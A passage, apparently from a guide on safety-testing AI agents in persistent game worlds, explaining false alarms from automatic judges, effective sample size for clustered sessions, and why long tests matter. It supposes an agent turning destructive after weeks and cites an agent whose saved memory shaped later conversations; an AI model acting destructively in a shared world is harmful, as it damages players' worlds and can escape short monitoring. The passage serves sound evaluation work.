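False alarms can outnumber real cases, as in the search for rare bots. An automatic judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 sessions. People would need to review the flagged sessions and some of the others to look for missed cases.

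### Why persistent worlds need longer tests

The calculation assumes independent sessions, but sessions in a persistent world affect each other. An agent may remember an insult, a player may come back for revenge, and a hole dug in one session can trap someone in a later one. In Shapira and colleagues' study, Ash saved a link to the constitution in its memory, so one conversation could change how it treated people in later conversations.

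Suppose testers run 3,000 sessions on 30 servers, with 100 sessions on each. If sessions on the same server tend to turn out alike, each additional session provides less new information. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent sessions as:

Effective sessions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of sessions per server, and r measures how similar sessions on the same server are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical results). If r is 0.1, the 3,000 sessions are equivalent to only about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to 30, and the bound is 10%.

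Testing on more servers helps, but it can't replace testing for longer. If an agent becomes destructive only when it runs out of nearby wood after three weeks, thousands of new servers that each run for an hour will never show the problem. Testers need to follow some worlds for as long as players would use them and record when each incident happens. They also need to repeat at least part of the test after any major change to the model, its instructions or its memory, because the earlier results came from a different agent.
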